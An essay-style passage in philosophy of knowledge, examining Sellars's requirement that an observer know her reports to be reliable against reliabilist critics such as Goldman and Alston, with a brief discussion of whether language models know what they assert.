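# Whether a speaker who cannot vouch for a report's reliability can know what it says, and whether language models know what they assert

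## Reports, reliability and knowledge

Philosophers have long asked what knowing something requires besides being right about it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) took up this question for reports in his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. A report is a statement that a speaker makes in direct response to how things are, rather than by inference, such as "This is green" on looking at a tie. In Sellars's view, a report expresses knowledge only if it is a reliable sign of the fact reported and the speaker knows that it is. Other philosophers find the second requirement excessive. The disagreement began with people reporting the colours of things, and it now bears on whether language models know what they assert.

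Suppose a ring on an electric stove heats up until it glows. The needle of a thermometer beside it moves to "hot". A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things says "red". So do a twenty-month-old child and her father. All four have responded correctly to the ring, and we can suppose they would do so nearly every time. Which of them knows anything about the ring?

Hardly anyone would pick the thermometer, and the father looks like the safe choice, but it is harder to say what he has that the thermometer lacks. In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons* (1995), Robert Brandom, a University of Pittsburgh philosopher who has built much of his own philosophy on Sellars's, asks what separates a parrot that squawks "that's red" at red things from a person who makes the same noise at the same moments. He answers that the person can tell what follows from "That's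 red" and what would be evidence for it, while the parrot can do neither. The parrot therefore has no concept of red, does not understand the noise it makes, and has no belief for the noise to express. The same goes for the thermometer and its needle.

Brandom treats small children in the same way. Suppose a boy of twenty months says, "The house is on fire." If his seven-year-old sister said it, she would be making a claim, because she knows that a fire would put the family in danger, that they should get out, and that a kitchen full of smoke would be evidence of one. Her brother knows none of this, so on Brandom's view he has not claimed anything. If the child at the stove is at the same stage, she makes no claim either, like the parrot and the thermometer, and only her father does. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom describes the line as one between sentience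 and sapience, roughly between feeling and understanding. The parrot falls on the same side of it as the thermometer, even though the parrot is alive.

These comparisons rule out a theory on which responding reliably is all there is to knowledge, but they don't rule out one that requires reliable *belief*, so they don't prove Sellars right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* moves in two sentences from the remark that thermometers are reliable and know nothing to his further requirement that the subject know her belief to be reliable. But the thermometer lacks at least two things, concepts and a view about its own reliability. Brandom's explanation uses only the lack of concepts, and he grants that a creature with concepts can sometimes know something it cannot give reasons for. So the father might know that the ring is red without ever having considered how good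 his eyes are, and the thermometer would still know nothing.

Philosophers on the other side have used the thermometer to support their view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Frank Ramsey claimed in 1931 that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. In 1973, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. The thermometer in his analogy corresponds to the belief rather than the believer, so he is not committed to saying that thermometers know how warm it is.

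### More than true belief

A lucky guess is not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the case of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. When it does, his belief turns out to be true, but he did not know it. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Theaetetus* about a jury that a lawyer has tricked into believing something that happens to be true. He says in the *Meno*, in a passage quoted in Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, that a correct opinion is not knowledge until an explanation of why it is true ties it down.

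Twentieth-century philosophers turned this thought into a formula: a person knows that p if p is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true only by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case around 770. Travellers on a hot day see what they take to be water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. They had good reason to believe there was water there, and they were right, but they do not seem to have known it.

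People often use "know" more loosely than this. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may want only the number who would answer "Vienna", however they arrived at it, and some philosophers accept this weak sense of "know". People who say that a chatbot knows a lot of geography may mean only that it would answer many geography questions correctly. The argument about reliable speakers concerns the stronger sense, in which William does not know how the coin will land.

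### Internalism and externalism

Internalists hold that whatever turns a true belief into knowledge must be available to the knower. Externalists disagree, holding that it may be a fact about how her belief is connected to the world, even one she has never noticed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* presents the dispute as one about what justification consists in, though it notes that some externalists would rather say that knowledge does not need justification.

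An example shows the intuitive appeal of the internalist's case. A man believes that shares in a company called Telecom will fall sharply tomorrow, and a friend asks him why. He can't just repeat himself, and he can't appeal to the reliability of the mental process that produced his belief, because he knows nothing about it. He can say that Karen told him, but then he needs some reason to think that she is a good guide to share prices. Without one, his belief looks irrational, even if she is in fact an excellent guide.

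Externalists reply that reasons of this sort run out quickly. A person who sees a cube on the table believes that it is there, but may struggle to give any further reason. What seems to matter is that the cube is there and that her eyes are working. Similarly, if a tiger behind the tall grass causes someone to believe that a tiger is there, that connection surely counts in the belief's favour, whether or not he could discover it by reflection. Armstrong added that the facts that make a belief justified need not be the facts we use to check whether it is, just as a correct definition of albinism might be useless for finding albinos. This is a fair point, but it shows only that internalists need a further argument to get from how we check to what we are checking for, and they may have one.

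Sellars's view does not fit neatly into either externalism or internalism. His first demand, that a speaker's reports be reliable, is one an externalist could make, because reliability depends partly on the world around her and she cannot establish it by looking inward. His second demand, that she know her reports to be reliable, sounds internalist, but many internalists would reject it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for example, hold that a belief is justified when it best fits the person's evidence, and they take the evidence to depend only on her mental states. The father who sees the glowing ring would seem to have such evidence already, without considering his own track record. The second demand is therefore much more specific than internalism, and one can reject it without becoming an externalist.

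### Four things a speaker may lack

Saying that a speaker "cannot vouch for" her report conflates several failings. Suppose a woman sorts dyed yarn in a mill and calls out "green" when she sees a green skein.

She may simply be unreliable, because the lamps are poor or because she is colour-blind.

She may be reliable without believing that she is. Colin Radford described a similar case in 1966. Albert takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth I died. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned this history once and never forgot it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that Albert does tacitly believe it, and others that he doesn't know it.

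She may believe she is reliable without knowing that she is. If she got the idea from a horoscope, her belief may well be true, but only by luck, like William's belief about the coin.

Finally, she may know that she is reliable, because a foreman has checked her calls against a colour chart for years and told her the results, and still be unable to explain how her eyes and brain get from light to the word "green". The ability to explain this is separate from the others, since a colour-blind physiologist could explain colour vision in detail but be unable to sort reliably by colour.

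The philosophical dispute is about the third item, knowing that one is reliable. Sellars calls this the decisive hurdle and says the perceiver must know that utterances of "This is green" are symptoms of green objects in standard conditions. Fred Dretske disagreed, asking what an animal that inherits a reliable way of forming beliefs, and a tendency to act on them, would gain from a justification for thinking those beliefs reliable. Some philosophers take a middle position, that it is enough if somebody else can vouch for the speaker. Almost nobody is interested in the second item, merely believing that one is reliable, because such a belief adds nothing worth having if it came from, say, a horoscope.

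Nobody in the dispute requires a speaker to know how her capacity to make reliable reports works. Sellars requires that his speaker, Jones, be able to cite past cases as evidence that his utterances of "This is green" are reliable indicators. Jones needs memory and a little inductive reasoning for this, but no knowledge of optics. Internalists who insist on reflective access do not require a theory of the mechanism either. They accept that people cannot in general discover the causes of their beliefs by reflection, and for that reason they exclude those causes from what makes a belief justified. Even Brandom's test for understanding requires only that the speaker can tell what is a reason for what. So ordinary people's inability to explain how they see colours is no objection to Sellars, and the fact that the workings of a speaker's capacity are obscure is not by itself an objection to any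 kind of speaker.

### What makes a report a reliable indicator

Sellars ties the authority of a report to an inference. When someone says "This is green", one can infer from their saying it that a green thing is there. A reliable indicator is a sign whose occurrence, in given circumstances, makes it safe to infer the fact it is a sign of. Whether a sign is reliable therefore depends on the circumstances in which it occurs.

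Suppose the woman in the mill says "green" for 95 per cent of the green skeins that pass her and for 5 per cent of the others. Most people would call her reliable. If one skein in ten is green, then green skeins that she calls green make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 of all the skeins, and skeins of other colours that she calls green make up 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. She therefore says "green" for 0.14 of the skeins, and only 0.095/0.14, or about 68 per cent, of those are green.

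The two figures answer different questions. The 95 per cent tells us how she treats a skein, given its colour. Someone in the next room who hears her call "green" wants to go the other way, from the word to the colour, and for that the right figure is 68 per cent. It also moves when the mill changes its stock, although nothing about her eyes or her habits has changed:

| Green skeins in every 10,000 | Green, and she says "green" | Not green, and she says "green" | Chance that "green" is right |
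|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

She is right about 95 per cent of the skeins in each of these mills, so her overall accuracy does not reveal the difference. When one skein in ten is green, her verdict that a skein is *not* green is right more than 99 per cent of the time. For her verdict of "green" to be right 95 per cent of the time in that mill, she would have to cut the share of non-green skeins she calls green from 5 per cent to about half of one per cent.

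Neither Sellars nor the reliabilists, who speak of a high proportion of true beliefs to false ones, say how high the figure must be before the inference is safe. A more awkward problem is that a speaker who wants to know how reliable her reports are must know something about her surroundings as well as herself. If the mill stops dyeing much green yarn, her calls of "green" become poor evidence, and she may not notice. Sellars's phrase "standard conditions" rules out bad lamps, but it does not obviously cover how common green things are. Somebody also has to decide which surroundings to count, and that choice matters a great deal to those who let others vouch for the speaker.

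### The question for a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts the values so that the fragment that did come next would have received a higher probability, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Further training on sample answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check makes the model respond as an assistant. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models also write out long stretches of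 working first, or look things up on the web. Asked for the capital of Austria, such a model will almost always produce "Vienna". It is like the thermometer in that we can measure how often its answers on a subject are right, but an answer drawn from training responds to the wording of the question rather than to the thing it is about, as the father's "red" does. It is like the parrot in that it got its words by training. But on request it will also list what follows from Vienna's being the capital and what would be evidence for it, which the parrot could not do, so Brandom's quick dismissal of the parrot does not apply to the model without further argument. Nothing in the training guarantees that a model that usually gives the right answer can also tell how often it does, so a model could be as reliable as the woman in the mill without having had the equivalent of her foreman.

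## The view that the speaker must know the report is reliable

The woman in the mill could vouch for her calls because a foreman had checked them for years. In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, part VIII of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars (1956) argued that anyone who knows something by looking must also know that her reports are reliable. He led up to this argument earlier in the essay with a story about a necktie shop.

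### The necktie shop

In Sellars's example, John sells neckties. He has learned the colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in what Sellars calls standard conditions, which for colours means something like plain daylight. When he says "This is red" or "That is green", the other people in the shop nod in agreement.

Then someone invents electric lighting, and John is the last in the neighbourhood to install it. His neighbour Jim comes in for a tie, and John offers him a handsome green one. Jim says it isn't green and takes John outside, where John finds that it is blue. John suggests that it was green indoors and has changed. Jim replies that moving a tie from place to place doesn't change its colour. John wonders whether the electricity changes the colour and daylight changes it back. Jim says that would be a queer kind of change, and John has to agree.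 John protests that they *saw* that it was green, but Jim answers that they did not, because nobody can see what isn't so.

The next time a customer asks about the tie, John suppresses the impulse to say "It is green" and says "It is blue". He is inferring the color from what happened last time, not reporting what he sees, since he doesn't see that the tie is blue. Later he learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

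Sellars argues that nobody can understand "looks green" without already understanding "is green". This reverses the view that we build the idea of being green out of facts about how things look. When John says he *sees that* the tie is green, he attributes to his experience the claim that the tie is green, and he endorses that claim. When he says that the tie *looks* green, he attributes the same claim to his experience but withholds his endorsement, because he has some reason for doubt.

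Sellars accepts that the following is a necessary truth:

x is red if and only if x would look red to standard observers in standard conditions.

He denies that it defines "red". It is necessarily true because "standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look as they are. In ordinary life we specify those conditions with a vague, open-ended list that includes daylight but not John's new lamps. A person who can tell colours by looking must have some grasp of the list, because she must know where to put a thing to see its colour. Sellars concludes in section 19 that a speaker who says "This is green" must be in good light and must also know that light of this sort is good for seeing colours. She can therefore have the concept of green only as one of a whole battery of concepts.

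The story makes part of this view convincing, since once the light varies, John can't go on telling colours by looking unless he learns something about lamps. It is less clear what he knew before the lamps. He had never been in bad light, so he had no occasion to learn which light was good, but most people would say he knew that plenty of his ties were green. If section 19 is right, he did not know this and did not even fully have the concept of green. One could reply that his ignorance was harmless while all the light was good, and kept him from knowing only once the electricity came. Sellars could reply that John had only a habit that happened to suit his surroundings, and that his bewilderment in front of Jim is a sign of how little he had understood. The story fits both descriptions, so it doesn't show which is right.

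### Where an observation gets its authority

Empiricists hold that our knowledge of the world comes from experience. Part VIII discusses the traditional empiricist view that this knowledge rests on a foundation of observed facts. On this view, we know these facts without inferring them from anything, we could know them while knowing nothing else, and we ultimately settle every other factual claim by appeal to them. Sellars calls the belief in such a foundation one form of the Myth of the Given. He agrees that we can know by observation, without inference, that a tie is green, but he denies that we could know this while knowing nothing else. He thinks philosophers conflate these two claims because they assume that knowledge which presupposes other knowledge must have been inferred from it.

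His argument begins from a premise the traditional empiricist would grant. A statement expresses knowledge only if it is credible, in the sense of deserving belief, and the speaker makes it in a way that involves its credibility. Otherwise it expresses only her conviction, as William's announcement that the coin will land tails expresses only his. "2 + 2 = 4" deserves belief whoever says it and whenever they say it, so each utterance of it (each *token*) inherits its credibility from the sentence (the *type*). But whether an utterance of "This is red" deserves belief depends on what is in front of the speaker, so it has to get its credibility from the circumstances in which someone makes it.

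One possible explanation of how the circumstances give a report its authority is that the speaker is following the rules for using its words. Sellars argues that following a rule takes more than regularity. Thunder regularly comes after lightning, but it isn't following a rule. A person who follows a rule acts as she does because she takes her circumstances to be of a certain kind. So someone who follows the rule for saying "This is green" must already be aware that the thing is green, and her words get their authority from this earlier, wordless awareness. The awareness must then have authority of its own, which makes it the Given in its plainest form.

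Sellars explained his objection to self-vouching awareness more fully in "Epistemic Principles", the third of the lectures he published as "The Structure of Knowledge". He gave them at the University of Texas in 1971, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Directly apprehending a fact is supposed to be a success, like hitting the ball in baseball. But just as a batter can swing and miss, a person can seem to apprehend a fact when there is no such fact. We therefore need a criterion for telling real apprehension from apparent apprehension, and to know that we have apprehended a fact, we would have to know that the criterion was met. So the wordless awareness that was meant to end the demand for justification turns out to need justifying too. A defender of direct awareness might answer that we only have to apprehend the fact, and needn't also know that we have. An externalist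 will say much the same about Sellars's own requirement that the speaker know the report is reliable.

### The thermometer view and the two hurdles

Suppose, then, that we leave the wordless awareness out. On the simplest account, an utterance of "This is green" expresses observational knowledge just when it comes from an acquired tendency to say "This is green" if and only if one is looking at a green object in standard conditions. H. H. Price had criticised an account of this kind as the "thermometer view". Sellars agrees with Price that it won't do as it stands, but he sets out to revise it rather than discard it. (He lets a silent thought count as a report too, so nothing depends on anyone's speaking aloud.)

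The revised account faces two hurdles. The first is to identify something in the account that could count as a report's authority. Sellars says the only candidate is the inference from the report to the presence of the green object. This inference, from "she says that p" to "p", is the *reliability inference*. The *reliability condition* requires the report to come from a capacity that makes the inference safe. The condition has nothing to do with obeying rules; a report can be correct because it is an instance of behavior that the speaker's community has good reason to encourage.

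The second hurdle is the *recognition condition*, the requirement that the speaker know that such reports are reliable indicators. Laid out in steps, the argument for it runs like this:

1. A report expresses knowledge only if it has authority and the speaker in some sense recognises that authority.
2. The authority of "This is green" consists in the fact that one can infer the presence of a green object from the report.
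3. So only someone who is able to draw that inference can recognise the authority.
4. To draw it, she needs the concepts of green, of saying "This is green" and of standard conditions, and she needs to know that in standard conditions the saying is a sign of something green.

If we grant the first step, the others follow fairly easily. Sellars introduces that step with "we have seen", but he had argued earlier only that there must be some connection between the making of a statement and its authority. A reliable mechanism is such a connection. Even before the foreman checked her, the woman in the mill said "green" because the skein was green, which is much more than William had. One can accept all this and still see no reason why she must *know* about the connection. William Alston later objected along these lines that being justified differs from being able to show that one is justified.

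The necktie shop example gives this view a little support. If having the concept of green requires knowing which light to view things in, then everyone who understands her own report that something is green knows something about when to trust it. But the recognition condition requires her to know about her own utterances, not just about light. A colour-blind man may know that daylight is the right light for choosing a tie, yet be unable to report the tie's colour reliably.

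Sellars gives a better argument in "Epistemic Principles". He proposes that "I know that p" means roughly "p, and I have reasons good enough to support a guarantee", and that "He knows that p" means the same about someone else. How good the reasons must be depends on the occasion, so reasons that are good enough for buying a tie may not be good enough for giving evidence in court. If he is right, the unchecked woman does not know that the skein is green, because she has no reason to offer someone who wants to rely on her. The proposal suits conversations in which somebody wants to rely on what we say, but it suits others less well, such as when a mother remarks that her toddler knows where the biscuits are. Sellars allows that "know" has a closely related use in which no guarantee is in question, but he explains that use in terms of good reasons too, so it doesn't help with the toddler.

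McDowell's *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018) brings out a third consideration. An animal that runs from a predator is responding to something that is a reason for running, but it doesn't respond to it *as* a reason, because it can't step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it should be so inclined. On McDowell's reading, Sellars's talk of reasons applies primarily to creatures that can do this, and those creatures have a language. John does it when he is inclined to say "It is green" and holds back. The unchecked woman seems unable to do it for her calls of "green", at least if she has never had any idea how far to trust them. McDowell's account explains what Sellars values in a knower, but it doesn't prove that knowledge requires this ability, and McDowell grants that we make sense of animals by crediting them with beliefs and sometimes with knowledge.

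Sellars hedges about how strong the condition is. He says that the speaker must recognise the authority "in some sense", and that something "very like" the requirement on Jones is true. But he is firm that the speaker must know a general fact of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y", and that practical know-how is not enough.

### The regress

This last demand seems to make it impossible for anyone to begin acquiring observational knowledge. We naturally discover that one thing is a reliable symptom of another by observing a number of cases in which they go together. So to know that the tie in front of him is green, Jones must already have learned from earlier observations that his saying "This is green" is a reliable symptom of green things. Those observations would have to be knowledge too, which would require him to have known even earlier that his reports were reliable, and so on.

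Sellars answers that the objector misunderstands what we do when we say that someone knows something. We place an episode or state in the logical space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describe it empirically. The objector imagines each piece of knowledge as an event that earlier knowledge must have brought about. But if calling someone a knower credits him with a certain standing, then what matters is what he can justify now, and his past matters only because it trained him and left him with evidence.

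Sellars requires the speaker to know now that his utterances are reliable indicators, and to be able now to cite earlier particular facts in support of this. The speaker must therefore remember that those facts held, but he need not have known them at the time.

Suppose a girl of eighteen months says "green" when her father holds up a green cup. She does not yet have the concept of green, and she knows nothing about the colour of the cup. At six she has the concept, and she remembers that the cup was green and that she called it "green". From this and a few dozen similar memories, she concludes that when she calls something green in good light, it is green. From then on her reports of green things express knowledge. Before then she had never known by looking that something was green, so there is no earlier piece of knowledge for the objector to ask about.

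When the essay was new, readers could easily wonder how anyone can remember a fact she never knew. Sellars added a note to section 37 in the 1963 reprint, saying that a person can have direct knowledge of a past fact that she did not, and even could not, conceptualise at the time. Presumably the child had a visual sensation of the cup but no concept to apply to it, and at six she can apply the concept to what she recalls. If that is right, Sellars has not reintroduced the Given, because nobody is using the original sensation as a reason for anything.

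### Does the reply work?

The reply does answer the charge that the view leads to an endless series running back into the past. A fact can sometimes serve as evidence now even if the person did not know it at the time, which the objector assumes is impossible. A man may remember a noise that frightened him as a boy and realise only today that it was an owl. His memory is evidence that there were owls near the house, even though he knew nothing about owls then.

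The boy, however, did know that he was hearing a noise. The infant's position is stranger because of another of Sellars's doctrines, which he calls psychological nominalism. McDowell explains it as the thesis that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts depends on having a language. If so, the infant was not aware of *any* fact about the cup, and at six she must remember a fact of which she had been unaware. This is consistent, but it requires a great deal of memory, particularly as hardly anyone remembers much from the age at which they learned their colour words. It might help to suppose that children come to know colours gradually, with no single first moment of knowledge. That would fit what Sellars says about acquiring habits of response piecemeal, and he also remarks in this passage that he is oversimplifying.

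A more serious difficulty is that the girl's evidence depends on the same eyes whose reliability she is trying to establish. Her evidence that her reports are reliable is that the cup was green when she said "green", and she knows this by remembering what she saw. If her eyes had misled her about the cup, she would now misremember its colour and count the mistake as a success. John could have done the same in the first week of electric light. Going over his sales from memory, he would have remembered every tie he had called green as green and concluded that he had made no mistakes.

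Sellars saw at least part of this problem. In the 1971 lecture he considers the charge that his account of why perceptual beliefs are likely to be true is circular, because it relies on facts about how people learn languages, which we know only through perception and memory. He concedes that we could not have used induction from what we perceive to arrive at the principle that perception and memory deserve trust. But he says we have to be in this framework to think or perceive at all.

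This is hard to square with the 1956 essay, in which Jones gives inductive reasons for trusting his reports, unless we distinguish a narrow claim from the general principle. The narrow claim is that when Jones says "This is green" something green is there, and induction can support it as long as nobody is questioning perception and memory in general. Sellars argues for the general principle differently, from what it takes to have thoughts and a language at all. The earlier answer to the regress therefore depends on the later one.

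The later argument is open to question, because the fact that we can't think without trusting perception doesn't obviously show that perception is trustworthy. Sellars can add that, for colours, "standard conditions" means conditions in which things look as they are, so it is hard to see how a whole community could be wrong about the colour of everything it sees in daylight. But this helps an individual less, since she may be colour-blind or standing under the wrong lamp. Also, if every competent speaker acquires her basic trust in perception along with her language, without first having to establish that it is well founded, an externalist will ask why her belief about the tie should have to meet a higher standard.

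Sellars begins to answer the individual's problem in section 38. He rejects both the view that knowledge rests on a foundation that nothing supports and the view that it goes round in a circle. He thinks that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself, in that we can question any claim, though not all of them at once. John discovered his mistake in this way. The tie looked blue outside, and since neither he nor Jim was prepared to believe that ties change colour at the shop door, he had to give up another belief. He could not have found the mistake by consulting his record. He needed a neighbour and the chance to see the tie outside. A speaker who is never corrected may think her record is perfect and be quite wrong about her reliability.

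### Whether the condition turns observation into inference

Brandom accepts much of what Sellars says about observation but thinks the recognition condition should be dropped. He argues for this in a study guide to the 1997 edition of Sellars's essay and in other works, and McDowell (2019) responds in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?* They disagree partly about whether Sellars wanted to reject all empiricism or, as McDowell maintains, only the traditional kind.

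McDowell reports Brandom's objection that the condition would make observation a kind of inference. The woman in the mill would reason like this: "I feel inclined to call this skein green. When I feel so inclined, the skein is nearly always green. So this one is green." She would infer the skein's colour from her own inclination, roughly as a doctor infers measles from a patient's spots. But Sellars insists that we know such things without inference. Brandom concludes that a speaker can appeal to her own reliability only after the fact, if anyone asks. He also holds that in some cases she need not be able to appeal to it at all, provided that somebody else can.

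Sellars's 1971 lecture contains a reply of sorts. He imagines Jones looking at a red apple and coming out with "Lo! Here is a red apple." If Jones later has to justify himself, he can reason that he has just said this, that nothing about the situation counts against it, and that there is therefore good reason to believe that a red apple is in front of him. Jones did not come to believe in the apple through this inference. He saw the apple, and reasoned about having seen it only afterwards. The inference is odd because its main premise is that the very belief it is meant to justify has occurred. Sellars thinks this is why philosophers have taken such beliefs to justify themselves.

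Sellars's condition concerns what an observer knows and could say, and she can know something without having used it as a premise. So the charge fails if it is that Sellars has every observer infer what she sees.

McDowell's own reply goes further, building on the remark in section 38 that one piece of knowledge can rest on another in two "logical dimensions". In one, general claims rest on observation reports, which serve as evidence for them. In the other, observation reports rest on general knowledge, and McDowell argues that this support is not inferential. If someone doubts my claim that a tie is green, I may say, "This is a good light for telling what colour something is." That supports my claim, but not as a premise from which the tie's colour follows, since the light would have been just as good if the tie had been blue. I am defending my right to say what colour things are here,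 whatever colour I say they are. In McDowell's view, the speaker's reliability supports her claim in the same way. She can cite it at the time as well as afterwards, by saying that she can tell a green thing when she sees one, and doing so does not make her knowledge of the colour inferential.

A critic could point out that once we add that the speaker said "green", we do have an argument that the tie is green. McDowell grants that if we accept that she speaks with authority, we can infer from her words that the tie is green. But he thinks we accept that it is green because we take her to know it, rather than first establishing that it is green and then crediting her with knowing it.

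The distinction is good, but Sellars's later work does not fit it neatly. According to McDowell, Sellars mentions the reliability inference in part VIII only to explain what reliability is, and the speaker's authority doesn't rest on that inference. In the 1971 lecture, however, Sellars says that the justification of Jones's belief about the apple is inferential, and in a note he says that he had made a similar point, less clearly, in sections 32 to 39 of the essay. On this evidence, Brandom is closer than McDowell to Sellars about the *form* of the justification, which is an inference that the speaker can produce after the fact. McDowell is right that none of this makes the original observation an inference, and that Sellars always requires the speaker to be able to produce the justification herself.

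The mill case also casts doubt on McDowell's claim that when I defend my right to speak on a topic, I leave aside what in particular I say about it. If few of the skeins are green, the woman's verdict of "not green" is much more likely to be right than her verdict of "green". She may therefore have a good right to the first verdict and a rather poor right to the second, although both are about the same skeins in the same light. McDowell could narrow the topic to the woman's authority to call things green. The support for that authority would still not be a premise about this skein, but it would now depend on what she says.

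McDowell's distinction leads him to criticise Sellars's most famous phrase. If "This is a good light" defends my right to speak about colours, it justifies what I say only indirectly. So he calls it "not completely felicitous" to describe the space of reasons as the space of justifying what one says. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, he objects instead to Sellars's contrast between calling a state knowledge and describing it empirically. We often learn by experience that somebody knows something, and Sellars himself speaks of facts about what people know, so it is odd to deny that we describe people when we say what they know. McDowell suspects that Sellars was misled by an analogy with ethics, where philosophers often contrast description with evaluation. Neither correction affects Sellars's main point, that when we say someone knows something, we credit him with a certain entitlement.

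The first correction does affect how demanding the recognition condition is. Most adults could truly say, with some confidence, that they can tell a green thing when they see one, and on McDowell's account this expresses the awareness of their own reliability that they need. Sellars's Jones must also be able to cite past cases that show he is reliable.

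## The view that reliability is enough

The woman in the mill was calling green skeins "green" because they were green, even before the foreman checked her. Reliabilists think she knows a skein is green if it is green and she came to believe this in a reliable way (leaving aside the kind of luck in Gettier's cases), even if she has never wondered how good her eyes are. In Sellars's terms, reliabilists keep the reliability condition but apply it to beliefs rather than utterances, and they drop the recognition condition.

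### Armstrong and Goldman

David Armstrong compared beliefs with thermometers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined knowledge that does not rest on inference as belief with properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature. When a working thermometer reads 20 degrees, the laws of physics ensure that the surrounding air is at 20 degrees. A belief that a skein is green counts as knowledge if a similar law connects such beliefs with green things.

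A guarantee is a demanding requirement. The woman in the mill says "green" for 5 per cent of the skeins that are not green, so her saying it does not guarantee that the skein is green. Armstrong could look for a narrower property, such as her having looked squarely at the skein in daylight, when perhaps she is never wrong. In that case some of her reports express knowledge and others don't, and she may not know which.

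Alvin Goldman asked for less in his 1979 essay "What Is Justified Belief?", which many epistemologists later regarded as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using the word "justified" or any of its relatives, such as "reasonable". He allowed himself only truth, causes and plain psychological notions like belief. Suppose Arthur justifiably believes two things from which a third follows. He believes the third as well, but only because he hopes it is true. He has good grounds for it, yet his belief is not justified, because the grounds had nothing to do with his forming it. So what matters is how a belief came about. Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones, and Goldman proposed that this explains why we call some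 beliefs justified and others not. Two of his principles matter here:

1. If a reliable process produced a belief, the belief is justified. This covers perception, which does not start from other beliefs.
2. If a person reasoned her way to a belief from others, it is justified provided that those others were justified and the reasoning is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads from true beliefs to true conclusions.

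Goldman did not specify how often a reliable process must be right, except that it must be right well over half the time and need not be infallible. Reliability can also be measured either by how often the process is right in the actual world or by how often it would be right across other possible circumstances too. These measures can give very different results. If a mill happened to stock only green yarn for a year, a man who called everything green would be right about all the yarn that year, but he would have been wrong about any other color.

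Goldman's theory is historical. It makes justification depend on how a person came to hold a belief, whereas Sellars asks what a speaker can justify now. On Goldman's view, two people with the same thoughts and memories today could hold the same belief, and only one of them be justified.

### Children, dogs and forgotten lessons

The girl who remembered the green cup worked out at six that she was good at recognising green. Suppose that at four she already had the concept and was just as accurate, but had not yet worked this out. She looks into the kitchen and tells her father that the cup on the table is green. On Sellars's view, she does not know what colour the cup is. Most parents would say that she does, and reliabilists can agree.

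Reliabilists also often appeal to animals. Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, takes it as obvious that infants and dogs know about their surroundings through perception. Burge, in *Entitlement*, traces the contrary view to philosophers' long preoccupation with grander kinds of knowledge, such as science and mathematics, which led them to "hyper-intellectualized" accounts of what we learn by looking. He distinguishes justification, which is warrant through reasons, from entitlement, which is warrant without them, and holds that perceptual beliefs mainly have entitlement. Burge is not a reliabilist in Goldman's sense, since he thinks warrant cannot be reduced to anything else, but he agrees that a perceiver can know what is in front of her without reasons to believe it.

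The dog is a weaker example against Sellars than the four-year-old. Brandom would say that a dog has no concepts and therefore no beliefs, so a reliabilist would have to argue separately that the dog has a belief before she could say that a reliable process produced it. The four-year-old has the concept and the belief, and lacks only what the recognition condition requires.

Most adults who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria have forgotten where they learned it. On Goldman's theory, their belief is still justified if both the lesson and their memory were reliable. Alston adds that he often takes himself to know that his wife is upset when he would struggle to say how he can tell.

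This last example is less damaging to Sellars than it looks. He never requires speakers to know how they get things right, and after some years of marriage the husband could probably recall a few occasions when he was right. A woman who has forgotten her geography lessons may also know that she is good at capitals. The examples that do trouble Sellars's view involve people who have no idea how accurate they are, such as Radford's Albert, whose case is itself disputed.

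Reliabilists also argue that requiring knowledge of reliability leads to a regress. Suppose that to know the skein is green, the woman must know that her reports of green are reliable. If the same rule applies to that knowledge, she must also know that she is reliable about her own reliability, then that she is reliable about *that*, and so on. Sellars's answer about remembered facts does not help here, because the regress does not run back in time; she would need all of this knowledge now.

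He can stop the series by limiting the rule to observation reports, since the woman knows about her reliability by induction. But that induction relies on her eyes and memory, as the girl's did, so anyone who wanted assurance about the first report will want it here too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects the demand for prior knowledge of reliability with the ancient problem of the criterion, which is that we must know some truths to tell which sources to trust, but need a trusted source to identify those truths. One could escape scepticism by supposing that we know some facts about our reliability without inference. But if the woman can know in this way that her eyes are reliable, it is hard to see why she couldn't also know the colour of a skein without relying on her belief about her eyes.

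### What Alston found wrong with the arguments

Alston defends the possibility of immediate knowledge, which does not owe its status as knowledge to anything else the person knows or justifiably believes. He does not defend reliabilism as such. Philosophers disagree about what turns true belief into knowledge, so he coins a neutral word, "epistemize", for whatever does so. If a true belief becomes knowledge through its relation to the person's other beliefs, they epistemize it mediately, and anything else that makes it knowledge epistemizes it immediately. A normal perceptual process might epistemize a belief immediately, as might direct experience of the thing or, for "2 + 3 = 5", simply thinking about the sum. Refuting one of these candidates would not refute the others, so he considers only arguments that would rule out all of them.

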